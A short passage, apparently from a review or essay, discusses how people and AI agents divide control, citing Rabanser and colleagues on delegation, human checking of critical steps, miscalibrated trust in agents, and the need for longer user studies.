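Another question is how people and agents should divide control and hand it over to each other. Rabanser and colleagues suggest delegating tasks fully where the agent is consistent and safe, and having a person check critical steps where its failures are hard to predict. They point out that coding assistants could spread despite their mistakes because people check their work. But a check works only if the person notices the mistake. In the plan study, even people who could both edit and supervise ended up with wrong results in 44% of tasks.

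Finally, Rabanser and colleagues ask whether people perceive an agent's reliability accurately, and whether experience corrects their mistakes. Fluent language may make people trust an agent too much, while a widely reported failure may make them trust it too little. The researchers call for studies that follow users over time. Participants in the cooking study played for just over five minutes, and the other three studies took about an hour or less. The operators at the ENEOS chemical plant, by contrast, had six months to get to know their agent.
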